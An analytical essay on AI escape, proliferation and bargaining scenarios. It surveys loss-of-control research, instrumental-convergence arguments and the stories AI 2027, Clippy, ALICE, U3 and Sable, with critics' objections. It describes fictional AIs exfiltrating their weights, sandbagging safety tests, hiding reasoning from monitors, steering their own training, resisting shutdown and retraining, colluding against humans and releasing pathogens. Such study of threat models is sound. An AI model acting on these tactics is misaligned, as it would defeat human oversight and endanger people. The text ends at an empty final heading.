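# Escape, spread and bargaining by misaligned AI in scenario models

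## What these scenarios describe and how they are built

An AI escape scenario describes how an AI might leave its developer's control, run on other people's computers, and then fight or negotiate with humans. Such scenarios belong to a wider literature on loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely and how severe this would be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, found "weak plausibility" for these scenarios and treated that as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible.

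The AI in these scenarios is usually misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. A misaligned AI may flatter its users or hide a failed task without any larger plan. A planned escape generally requires an adversarially misaligned AI, which has long-term goals of its own and knowingly works against its developers to achieve them.

### Weights, compute and copies

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models improve until they surpass humans at every task. The weights of OpenBrain's leading model fill several terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. The weights are useless without compute, the specialised chips and data centres that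 train and run models. Compute is harder to obtain than storage and costs a leading company billions of dollars.

Loading a model's weights onto chips starts a copy of it, and with more chips, many copies can run at once from the same weights, each on a different task. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3, which are estimated to equal 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at thirty times normal speed. Unlike a human fugitive, who is in one place and can be stopped by a single arrest, an AI can have copies in its developer's data centre and on a rented server abroad at the same time, and deleting one leaves the others running.

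*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper on the motives of artificial agents, argues that software that can copy itself exactly has reason to preserve its goals but need not place much value on any one copy. An escaped AI might therefore sacrifice copies freely, and humans who want to stop it must find every copy or take away what the copies run on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things such an AI depends on: data centres, networks, power, production and robots. According to the paper, an AI operating across the world would need all five, but some of them could be enough for it to survive in a single region.

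An AI escapes when it starts running on computers its developer does not control, whether or not anyone notices. Escape often involves exfiltration, in which the AI or a thief copies the weights out of the developer's systems. Proliferation may follow, with more copies running in more places and under more organisations. A host is a government, company or group that knowingly runs an escaped AI on its own compute.

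### Why an AI would avoid shutdown

The usual motive in these stories goes back to a 2008 talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he asks the audience to consider a robot whose goal is to play chess. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so by its own standard shutdown is a very bad outcome, and the robot will act to prevent it. By the same reasoning, Omohundro predicted that the robot would break into other machines to copy itself and would gather resources with no particular concern for whom it hurt. The argument doesn't assume that the robot fears death, and it applies to almost any other goal.

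Retraining poses a similar problem. It leaves the machine running but changes its goals. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes an attempt to change the chess robot so that it also values playing checkers. The robot resists, because a robot with both goals would play less chess. Bostrom generalised both points in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include continuing to exist and keeping one's present goals, and Bostrom considered the second in a sense more fundamental.

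The argument is conditional, and Omohundro (2016) later reduced it to a single if-then statement in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. It applies to an AI that has a goal extending beyond its own shutdown and enough foresight to see how shutdown would affect that goal. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model fits this description. There are also exceptions in which an AI could have reason to change its goals. Bostrom observed that an agent may lose good deals if nobody trusts it to keep its side, and that it could then have reason to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify the change. Omohundro's 2013 paper adds that a system that has become very poor might accept payment for modifying its goals.

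An AI with a reason to avoid shutdown does not necessarily have a reason to escape. The attempt can fail, and discovery may bring on the shutdown it hoped to avoid. An AI that can already use its developer's data centres freely also stands to lose a good deal by leaving them. Steven Veld depicts this reasoning in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story for the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In it, an adversarially misaligned AI named Agent-4 treats exfiltrating its own weights as a last resort, because doing so would leave it with little compute, no alibi and no powerful ally.

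### From motive to ending

Most escape scenarios follow some part of a sequence of six steps.

1. A motive to leave. The AI expects shutdown, retraining or tighter restrictions, or it sees better prospects for its goals elsewhere.
2. A way out. The AI copies its weights to outside machines, or allows a thief to take them, or people publish them.
3. A first foothold. At least one copy runs on outside compute that the AI has rented or hijacked, or that a host has supplied.
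4. Growth in copies and compute. The foothold pays for, seizes or attracts more hardware, and the AI proliferates.
5. Leverage over humans. The AI becomes able to do enough to people, or for them, that they have a reason to make concessions.
6. An ending. Humans suppress the AI, or the two sides coexist by agreement, or the AI achieves a takeover, meaning lasting power over humanity against its will.

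Each step rests on its own assumptions, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's safety team tests a model named Agent-2 and finds that, if it escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. Those abilities cover the foothold and some of the growth. The tests do not show whether Agent-2 would try any of this, and the story leaves in doubt how well it would do over the following weeks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also distinguishes the capability of real systems to undermine control from their propensity to use it, and calls for research on both.

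Many scenarios skip steps. The misaligned AI in the main story of *AI 2027* doesn't need to escape, since it can pursue its goals from inside the company. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of that story, the first AIs to spread do so after developers openly release capable models, so they need no motive or skill to escape. A scenario may also end with an AI that has a foothold but no leverage over anyone.

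The three endings are not clear-cut, suppression least of all. Gruetzemacher divides it into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and threat neutralisation, which removes the danger before people turn the networks and data centres back on. A contained AI might still have dormant copies on scattered devices. If people relax containment too soon, they face the same threat again, after already bearing the losses from the shutdown.

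### Covert, open and assisted escape

In a covert escape, the developer does not know that copies of the AI are running elsewhere, and nobody is hunting for them. But the AI must avoid attention, which limits how fast it can acquire compute, and it can hardly make demands in its own name. An open escape puts governments on alert but allows the AI to advertise for hosts and to bargain. An AI can also move from covert to open escape. Veld's Agent-4, for example, first places its weights secretly on a few outside machines and only later publishes them and writes to political leaders.

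A misaligned AI could escape by itself, or people could release it. The Singapore Consensus notes that loss of control could also follow from deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems, which pursue goals with little supervision. The term "rogue AI" covers both cases because it refers to any AI operating outside effective human control. A release could happen sooner than an escape, because an AI that breaks out has to defeat its developer's security, whereas a released one can be much weaker. Some cases fall in between, as when an AI with security duties lets human spies steal its weights and covers their tracks.

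Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally works against human control, from accidental loss of control, in which people become too dependent on AI systems or many systems interact faster than anyone can supervise. The accidental kind may involve no escape. Gruetzemacher proposes planned escalation against adversarial AIs, because they adapt to each countermeasure, and automatic circuit breakers for accidents, because a runaway interaction stops once the links between the systems are broken.

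### Narratives, forecasts and exercises

Scenario work on these questions takes three forms: written narratives, numerical forecasts and role-playing exercises. *AI 2027* is mainly a narrative, though it draws on the other two. Its writers say they began with the present day and repeatedly asked "what would happen next", writing one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times, until they had a story they found plausible. They also drew on about 25 exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They concede that "much of this is guesswork".

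*AI 2027* has two endings. The authors say they were not aiming at any particular outcome when they wrote the first, in which the race to build stronger AI continues. They wrote the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The first is therefore closer to a prediction, and the second is closer to a demonstration that certain choices could lead to a better outcome.

Writing events down in order exposes gaps. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the group, while drafting a later scenario, wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist. The writers went back and added an earlier crash programme to build it. The problem could have gone unnoticed in an abstract proposal for a pause. The essay also recommends asking at each point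 whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests, which catches plots where someone conveniently fails to react.

A coherent narrative shows that a sequence of events is consistent with its premises, but not that the sequence is likely. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that readers can't tell from a story which parts its writers are sure of, that writing in detail can make writers overconfident, and that both readers and writers may anchor on the one path described. Even if each step in a ten-step story is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the story has only about an 11 per cent chance of unfolding as written.

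One remedy is to write several stories with different premises. Veld made two main changes to *AI 2027*: OpenBrain has close domestic rivals, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. He kept the timeline fixed to make the stories easier to compare. But he also made smaller changes, including a more competent US government and more persuasive AIs, so the two main changes alone do not explain the different outcome. He thinks the course of the story depends less on its starting year than on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does most AI research. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) takes a more schematic approach in *AI Scenarios 2030*, combining six critical uncertainties into five contrasting narratives. It leaves out any new UK government intervention so that officials can test policies against the narratives.

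AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. On one test of software repair, the authors had expected a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5 per cent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. This is a respectable record, even though the authors graded their own predictions. But the predictions that had come due concerned capabilities, revenue and computing power, and their accuracy is little evidence of whether an AI would try to escape or what governments would do about it. The authors consider the story up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because up to that point they could extend existing trends. They think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to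 about five times slower or faster than they describe.

In an exercise, people decide what happens next. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players, which the group has run more than 30 times with participants including AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen its weights. No two runs have gone the same way. Most end with superintelligence, which is sometimes misaligned and sometimes obedient. Cyberattacks always occur, and a few runs have escalated to a world war. Because each player pursues the interests of an assigned role, an exercise can reveal reactions that a lone author would have missed. The frequencies are poor evidence of real-world odds, since every run starts from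 the same position and the players are guessing how a president or an AI would behave. The organisers start in April 2027 because it is the last point in their story that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. In Veld's version, Agent-4 escapes and approaches governments six months or more after that.

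## Four stories in which an escaped AI fights or makes demands

Between 2022 and 2025, several writers on AI risk published stories in which an AI escapes and then turns against humans. Three of these AIs, Clippy, U3 and Sable, win. The story of a fourth, ALICE, breaks off when the AI telephones the president of the United States.

### Clippy

Gwern wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) to describe a very fast takeover using only effects already known from machine-learning research. A researcher at a fictional company, MoogleBook, starts an experiment and leaves it running overnight. It trains a model by rewarding it for success at a huge range of tasks. The experiment is too small to require a report and a month's notice under an international agreement.

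During the night the model works out that it is a program in training and that its reward is also software. It then reads an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy and wonders whether it might be Clippy. It initially puts the probability at about 0.001 per cent. But an AI that seized its own computers could set its reward as high as it liked, and even a tiny probability multiplied by a reward that large outweighs everything else. The model begins to act a little as Clippy would, treats its own actions as further evidence, and grows more confident. It then reasons, along Omohundro's lines, that to keep the reward coming, Clippy must make sure nobody can interrupt its computers.

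Clippy escapes easily because MoogleBook, which wants agents that can use real websites, has given it live internet access. It breaks into a badly written site and copies its own weights, about 50 terabytes, to the site's server. The transfer is too small to set off MoogleBook's alarms, and the researcher is asleep.

Clippy does not know that nobody has noticed it. If undetected, it would do best to grow quietly for years or decades, but waiting would be fatal if its developer were already hunting for it, because it has only one copy. Clippy can't rule that out, so it moves fast. Gwern calls this an understandable mistake. Clippy's choice is a reason to doubt the common assumption that an undetected AI will be patient.

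Clippy decides that earning money honestly would be too slow, so it steals several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency. It spends the money on cloud computing at $50 million an hour, using synthetic faces on video calls with sales staff. It then exploits a flaw in a common operating system to take over about a billion devices, which gives it more than 10,000 times the compute it started with. It uses this compute to train a much larger successor, Clippy2. A training run of that size would normally take a network of hijacked devices decades, but Clippy finishes in days because it has found a more efficient training method.

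A few people help Clippy without knowing it, some by selling access to their own computers and others by acting as go-betweens in buying compute. The only effective alarm comes from a government laboratory's own AI, which tells its overseers to shut everything down. The managers run it a second time to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the machine before it can answer. By midweek a few experts understand what is happening, and on Thursday the authorities disconnect large parts of the internet. The big cloud companies comply and a recession follows, but many independent networks keep running. Clippy2 starts up the same day and kills humanity within about a month. Clippy blackmails some individuals for access to their machines, but it never asks humanity for anything, because by then humans have nothing it needs.

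### ALICE

*Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (Mukobi, 2023) depicts a conversation in early January 2025 between the director of a new federal institute and a scientist who has investigated an AI's escape. Mukobi offered the story as one way that AI might match humans within about a year, and expected most of its guesses to be wrong. No such escape had happened by the end of January 2025.

In the story, Google DeepMind automates about half of its AI research by August 2024 and more than 90 per cent some months later. By December its models are improving dozens of times faster than human researchers alone could improve them. Over a weekend that month, the most advanced model escapes by manipulating Google employees and exploiting unknown software flaws. The company's chief executive announces the escape on 26 December and says the model is running without authorisation in at least seven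 Google data centres and possibly elsewhere.

Early detection does not help much, because nobody has a working system for tracking what the world's AI chips are running, so the government cannot tell where the copies are. Within days people lose millions of dollars to scams, threats force others to deliver raw materials to unknown recipients, and attacks on infrastructure begin. Some people join cults that worship a "digital god" and carry out its instructions. The government learns from these cults that the AI calls itself ALICE.

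The scientist suspects that ALICE may already be changing its own design, but thinks it needs more compute to improve itself reliably. It also needs money, influence and perhaps materials for robots, and powerful institutions control much of this. These shortages are the only good news he can offer, and because of them he suggests that ALICE may want to trade. An assistant then interrupts to say that ALICE has called the president on a secure line and has demands, but the story ends before anyone states them.

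Readers who commented on *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* disagreed about the call. One argued that an AI needs little compute just to run, so ALICE could spread to tens of millions of ordinary devices and would have no reason to trade fairly, though it might pretend to. Another thought ALICE was stalling because humans had discovered it before it could defend itself. The disagreement is largely about hardware, because governments have much less to offer ALICE if it can run on ordinary devices than if it needs data centres, which they control.

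### U3

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) follows U3, a model that a fictional company, OpenEye, trains in the first half of 2025. By October, U3 writes almost all of the company's code. It defeats OpenEye's oversight and escapes twice without anyone noticing, once by giving itself to spies and once by getting onto the internet from a poorly secured cloud server.

Copies of U3 also remain inside OpenEye, where most of U3's further improvement takes place, and they work closely with the copies outside. Because OpenEye, its developer, keeps providing the data centres, U3 avoids the shortage that ALICE faces. The outside copies can do work that OpenEye would stop if it knew.

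U3 needs people to do much of that work. It designs pathogens in simulation and persuades scientists to run the necessary tests by telling them they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It provokes a conflict between the United States and China, hoping for a full nuclear war, but that war doesn't happen. In June 2026 it releases the pathogens in 30 major cities. It has already vaccinated criminal groups and cults that it expects to be easy to manipulate. These groups help it build industrial bases so that it can recover faster than the other survivors.

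As civilisation collapses, U3 offers the remaining humans vaccines and crops resistant to the new diseases if they surrender. Some refuse, but U3 outlasts them by the end of the year.

### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt AI development, wrote the story of Sable, an AI, as the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's chapter-by-chapter guide to the book, a company named Galvanic tests Sable by running it for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to solve hard mathematical problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes by the makers of a video version, quotes the book's description of Sable getting smarter as it uses more chips, like "200,000 brains sharing memories". Sable also reasons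 mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words.

After an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors no longer recognise thoughts about escape. Sable has no internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will soon train it further, reinforcing whatever thoughts led to correct answers. It therefore repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems, so that the training will build them into every later copy. It solves a few of the problems but leaves the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis, unproved because a proof would attract too much attention.

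Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies on their networks begin to cooperate. They steal Sable's eight-terabyte weights and obtain 2,000 chips. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether the chips come from theft, fraud, blackmail or diverted capacity. One copy now runs without supervision and directs the rest.

Sable tries to improve itself but stops, because more training would alter its goals and it doesn't yet understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand. Clippy trains a successor without this worry. Sable instead breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, which the company is about to offer to the public. Copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, take remote freelance jobs, cultivate lobbyists and supply criminal organisations. Others sabotage competing AI companies. Sable can't reach some military laboratories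 because they keep their computers off outside networks, and it fears that a rival AI will emerge there. It looks for a way to weaken human control without losing the power stations and data centres that humans maintain for it.

The answer is a contagious disease that causes several cancers about a month after a mild cold. Existing drugs are scarce and treat only some of the cancers. Sable-mini can propose a cure for a particular patient after working on the patient's genome for about an hour, so people devote every AI chip in the world to running it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, whose author also worked on *AI 2027*, people remain dependent because the virus keeps mutating. They always need new cures, and they can barely keep up even when they deploy AI as fast as possible.

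The deaths make people more dependent on Sable. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the population has died, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. A year later, the cancers return despite treatment, and factories build humanoid robots to replace the workers who die. Sable gains control of more machines without having to threaten anyone, because people ask for its help knowing that more would die without it.

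Three years after the first test, Sable understands its own mind well enough to improve itself without changing its goals, and it quickly becomes far more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining humans deliberately. Even if it didn't, its industry might kill them by overheating the planet.

### Where the plots differ

| | Clippy | ALICE | U3 | Sable |
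|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way out | Breaks into a website during training | Manipulates staff and exploits software flaws | Gives itself to spies; slips out through an insecure server | Shapes its own training, then steals its weights after release |
| Who notices | Nobody for several days | Its developer, almost at once | Nobody | Nobody |
| Compute | Rented with stolen money, then a billion hijacked devices | Google data centres and perhaps others | OpenEye's data centres, plus outside machines | 2,000 chips at first, later the world's supply |
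| Self-improvement | Trains a successor within a week | Uncertain | Mostly inside its developer | Only after three years |
| Human helpers | Sellers and go-betweens who know nothing | Threatened people and worshippers | Deceived scientists, criminal groups and cults | Isolated people, criminals, then almost everyone |
| What it asks for | Nothing from humanity as a whole | Demands that the story leaves unstated | Surrender in exchange for supplies | Nothing openly |

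Detecting an escaped AI makes little difference in these plots, because it helps only if people can also reach the hardware the AI runs on. DeepMind announces ALICE's escape almost immediately, and experts identify Clippy within a week, but nobody contains either AI. Clippy has spread too widely for a partial internet shutdown to stop it, and ALICE's pursuers can't find its copies.

How long each AI needs people matters more for a possible deal. Clippy needs human sellers and human-made devices for a few days. U3 needs scientists until its weapons work, and then a small number of survivors to rebuild industry. Sable needs power-station crews, chip factories and maintenance workers for years. During that time, humans could bargain by threatening to withhold their labour. They never do, because Sable protects itself by staying hidden, and they think Sable-mini is a product that helps them fight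 a disease.

Clippy, ALICE and Sable never find a government willing to protect them. The companies that run Sable do not know what they are running, so they are not hosts in the sense used here. Only ALICE reveals itself early enough to give governments much choice about how to respond.

### Terms after a victory

By the time U3 offers the survivors food and medicine in exchange for their surrender, they have little power to bargain. In a negotiation, each side makes concessions because the other can hurt it by refusing. Refusing U3's offer would condemn the survivors and only delay U3.

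Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose control of the whole future is worth 100, and an AI and humanity each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 of that value. Each side's outside option, meaning what it expects without a deal, is half of the remaining 80, or 40. If they avoid war, they have the full 100 to divide. Both are better off than in a war if each gets more than 40, so humanity could get anything between 40 and 60.

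Now suppose the war has happened and the AI has won. Of the original 100, 80 remains, and crushing the last resistance would use up 1 more. The AI's outside option is therefore 79, and the survivors' is zero. The AI would give up at most 1 for their surrender, and it could offer much less, because they would prefer almost anything to death. The survivors can still refuse, and accepting may be sensible, but the offer is an ultimatum because they have no way to improve its terms.

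The promise in such an ultimatum is also hard to rely on. Once the survivors have surrendered and depend on U3's crops, they cannot punish it for cutting off the supply, so it would keep its word only if it had its own reason to. Before the attack, people could have responded to a broken promise by shutting down OpenEye's data centres, if they had known that U3 was their opponent.

The supplies are valuable because U3 caused the shortage. Before the attack, humans would have traded something for better crops or medicines, but not control of the world. Sable's cures work in a similar way, except that Sable gets chips and automation in return and never explicitly asks for them.

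ALICE's call is the closest of these cases to a negotiation, because the US government still functions and institutions still hold compute and materials that ALICE lacks. Whether it is one depends on what ALICE could do if the president refused, and on what the president could do to ALICE. ALICE could instead be stalling. If every day of talks lets it copy itself to more machines, it can gain from talking even if it never intends to agree to anything.

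### Objections and replies

Much of the published criticism concerns Sable. Astral Codex Ten's review objected that the night of the test relies on an extra, unjustified assumption that an AI can get much smarter by running on more chips. This assumption turns a gradual story with many competing AIs into one in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. The review also found the plot needlessly dramatic, because companies and governments would probably hand AI control of the economy for profit, and Sable would not need hacking or a pandemic to gain it.

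*Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity*, a comment in an online discussion of the book, examined the same jump in more detail. Galvanic is impressed when Sable proves some modest theorems, although Sable could already prove the Riemann hypothesis with a few million dollars' worth of computing. The commenter would expect developers to find a weak version of the new technique first, study it on a small scale and then build a strong one. Slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world and might have helped with safety research. The commenter accepted that a company might find an innovation and scale it up quickly, but mainly doubted that such a large gain would go unmeasured.

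Yudkowsky and Soares answer a complaint about speed in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on their website. They say they deliberately chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have jumped from the first test to the final takeover. This is a fair defence of the three years Sable spends expanding. It doesn't address the hidden jump in ability on the first night, because a scenario can be slow overall and still depend on a sudden jump at the start.

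Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, drew a similar distinction. After *Contra Collier on IABIED* criticised her review, she withdrew her claim that the book relied on "FOOM", a term for extremely rapid self-improvement, but she maintained that the book's story makes sense only if the first AI to match humans differs radically from the systems before it.

AI in Context removed some of the disputed assumptions from its video. In the video, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly, much as a stronger version of a current model might. AI in Context argues that a dangerous situation might therefore arise without a major technical breakthrough. The video leaves open whether a developer would miss the change in ability, which the critics found hardest to believe.

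A simpler objection was that a year was too short for ALICE's rise. Mukobi replied that three years seemed more likely and that the main question was how much AI would accelerate AI research. If AI makes the work *x* times faster, progress that would have taken human researchers 20 years takes 20/*x* years, which is one year at 20 times the speed and four years at five times. Clippy's rise in a single week depends on an even larger acceleration, which Gwern explains partly by luck, as the model happens to find an improvement that most runs of its size would miss.

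Critics also doubt that these AIs could keep their plans secret. The commenter on Sable noted that Galvanic runs no serious tests of its new model before release, which makes it easier for Sable to hide what it can do. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, but not careful enough, partly because that is realistic. They also cite realism as part of the reason the story has only one AI of Sable's ability. In the plot, Sable's sabotage helps keep rivals from catching up, but this can't explain why no rival was close behind on the night of the test.

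In the discussion of ALICE, one reader argued that a superintelligent AI would cooperate until it could strike with overwhelming force, so humans would never get a warning like the one in the story. Another replied that AIs based on language models are often overconfident and might act too early, and that monitoring has some chance of catching them. U3 and Sable behave as the first reader expects, but ALICE gets caught before it is ready, which leaves room for a negotiation.

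An escaped AI also needs electricity, repairs and eventually new chips. One reader asked why nobody cut off ALICE's power. Another suggested that ALICE had used human agents to weaken government control in some areas, and that educated people with good instructions could build improvised power plants. In Gwern's story, Clippy solves the problem with swarms of microscopic machines, introduced in a single paragraph. Sable's story gives the constraint more weight, because humans and robots work for most of three years before anything comparable appears.

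In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that stricter controls on biological laboratories and better cybersecurity would help little. They reason that a superintelligence can use any channel for harm that it can use for good, and that if people close one it will find another, perhaps by founding a cult or buying robots. This argument is strongest once a superintelligence exists, but for most of the story Sable is not yet one. It can't safely redesign itself, reach the isolated military laboratories or do without human workers. Better defences could matter a good deal during those years, especially if they also revealed that Sable was there.

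*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects more broadly to the use of stories, saying that the book relies on parables and a long piece of fiction when it should offer a theory that evidence could disprove. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in the book that the details of Sable's plot are speculation, and they intend only the ending, in which humanity loses to a superintelligence, as a prediction. They compare this to a game against a chess program, which a human player can expect to lose without being able to predict the program's moves.

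This reply partly answers the worry that a long chain of events is unlikely to unfold as written. Sable has several ways to steal its weights and several ways to obtain chips, so it could still succeed if one of them failed. But every route begins with an AI that is far more capable than its developer realises and already wants to escape. The chess comparison assumes that such an AI exists, and the critics mainly doubt that an AI would reach that point unnoticed.

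## AI 2027, where the misaligned AI has no need to escape

Clippy, ALICE, U3 and Sable all break out of their developers' control. Agent-4, the adversarially misaligned AI in *AI 2027*, never tries to, but its successor still takes over the world in one of the story's two endings. OpenBrain knows that Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and relies on it for that reason, so the plot doesn't need the hidden jump in ability that Sable's critics found hard to believe.

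### The model that leaves and the model that stays

The story contains an escape, but the AI has no part in planning it. In January 2027, after tests suggest that Agent-2 could survive outside the company, OpenBrain decides not to release the model. The few people who know what Agent-2 can do include Chinese spies. In February, China steals the weights in under two hours, and its leading AI company, the fictional DeepCent, puts Agent-2 to work on its own research. Agent-2 now runs outside OpenBrain but doesn't rebel, because Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine it as mostly aligned.

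OpenBrain responds by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centres. The weights of the next model, Agent-3, fill about ten terabytes, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a similar theft would now take more than three months. A model copying itself out through the same connections would presumably take as long, unless it could tamper with the controls.

By August a few US officials are planning for a rogue AI. They mainly fear that it would ally with a foreign adversary in return for protection, and worry little about what it could do alone. AI 2027 compares this to Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, allied with its rivals and came back to destroy it. The officials and OpenBrain agree to build an emergency shutdown system for the data centres.

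Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so the collective goes through roughly a year of subjective time each week. Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid losing power. Individual copies don't mind being switched off, since that happens constantly in ordinary work, but the collective wants to preserve itself for much the same reasons that companies and bureaucracies do.

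Kokotajlo and colleagues see no reason for Agent-4 to escape from OpenBrain. The company has 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, compared with 10 per cent for all of China and 70 per cent for all American companies together, including OpenBrain. It has also put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity and assigned it to design the next model, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. Escaping would put all this at risk, because somebody would eventually notice.

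The figures in AI 2027 give a rough idea of what Agent-4 would lose by escaping. In June OpenBrain used 6 per cent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3. If the company already had a fifth of the world's compute, those copies used a little over 1 per cent of the world total. An escaped model with only a hundredth of that hardware could still run 2,500 copies, a substantial workforce. But OpenBrain spends another 25 per cent of its compute on experiments, and a shortage of compute for experiments limits its progress. On these numbers, an escaped AI could keep thinking and scheming but would struggle to build a successor that could compete with OpenBrain's.

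OpenBrain catches Agent-4 within weeks. Agent-3, which tests the new model, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as though Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Agent-4 had expected this test and deliberately underperformed on some unrelated tasks too, so that the safety tasks would not stand out, but it guessed wrongly which tasks the testers would use for comparison. Tools that read a model's internal activity also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. These tools raise false alarms, so the evidence is only suggestive.

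The safety team sets out its concerns in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. A new committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind. The vote is 6–4 in both endings, but the majority favors continued use in only one of them.

### The race ending

In the first ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 returns to designing Agent-5. Agent-4 now has the same problem its developers had, which is how to give an AI a chosen goal. It also isn't sure which of its own conflicting drives are its real goals. It puts off that question by building Agent-5 around a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

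OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027 and runs 400,000 copies with a shared memory. It assigns older models to watch them, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 can't keep up and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 has read the company's internal messages. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop it and makes sure none appears.

Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. It designs profitable products, helps with weapons research and advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, most of whom soon talk to it for hours a day. For them, losing it would be like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. This dependence gives Agent-5 bargaining leverage without it ever having to make a threat.

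By December Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but it decides against one because humans could probably still switch it off, and they have nuclear weapons and more physical power. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that a few years' delay matters very little to an AI that intends to colonise space, while it could lose everything in a failed coup. So it mostly follows the rules, and breaks them only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

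AI 2027 deliberately does not give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. It says the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That may be right, but only because the people in charge already want to believe Agent-5. They have decided that Agent-4 is probably safe, and they are afraid of losing to China. When China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop while it is winning, and he agrees. Agent-5 would need to be much more persuasive if the government were less frightened.

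In early 2028 DeepCent's newest model, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs have somewhat different goals but agree to support each other against the humans. Each warns its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and each government responds by giving its AI more control over the military and over new industrial zones. By the end of the year the American and Chinese zones produce a million robots a month.

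In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose ending the arms race that they have encouraged. Both countries would replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which they say will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The governments accept, but Consensus-1 combines the goals of the two misaligned AIs, and it has no rival. It waits while the robot economy grows and people come to trust it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

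### How Consensus-1 makes a promise credible

Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 don't trust each other, and each could gain by making an agreement and then breaking it. To prevent this, they design a successor, Consensus-1, to carry out their compromise. They then replace themselves with it a few data centres at a time, while each checks that the other keeps pace.

If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own hardware that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's hardware. Each further data centre converted adds to what a cheater would have to fight. Either side can hide a few data centres from the other, but the new AI will search for them once it runs most of that side's hardware.

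The scheme requires both AIs to know how to build a successor whose goals reliably match the agreement. No one can do this today, and Agent-4 managed it for Agent-5 only by choosing a very simple goal. Each side must also control a large amount of hardware. An escaped AI on rented servers would have little to convert, so it would need another way to make its promises believable.

### The slowdown ending

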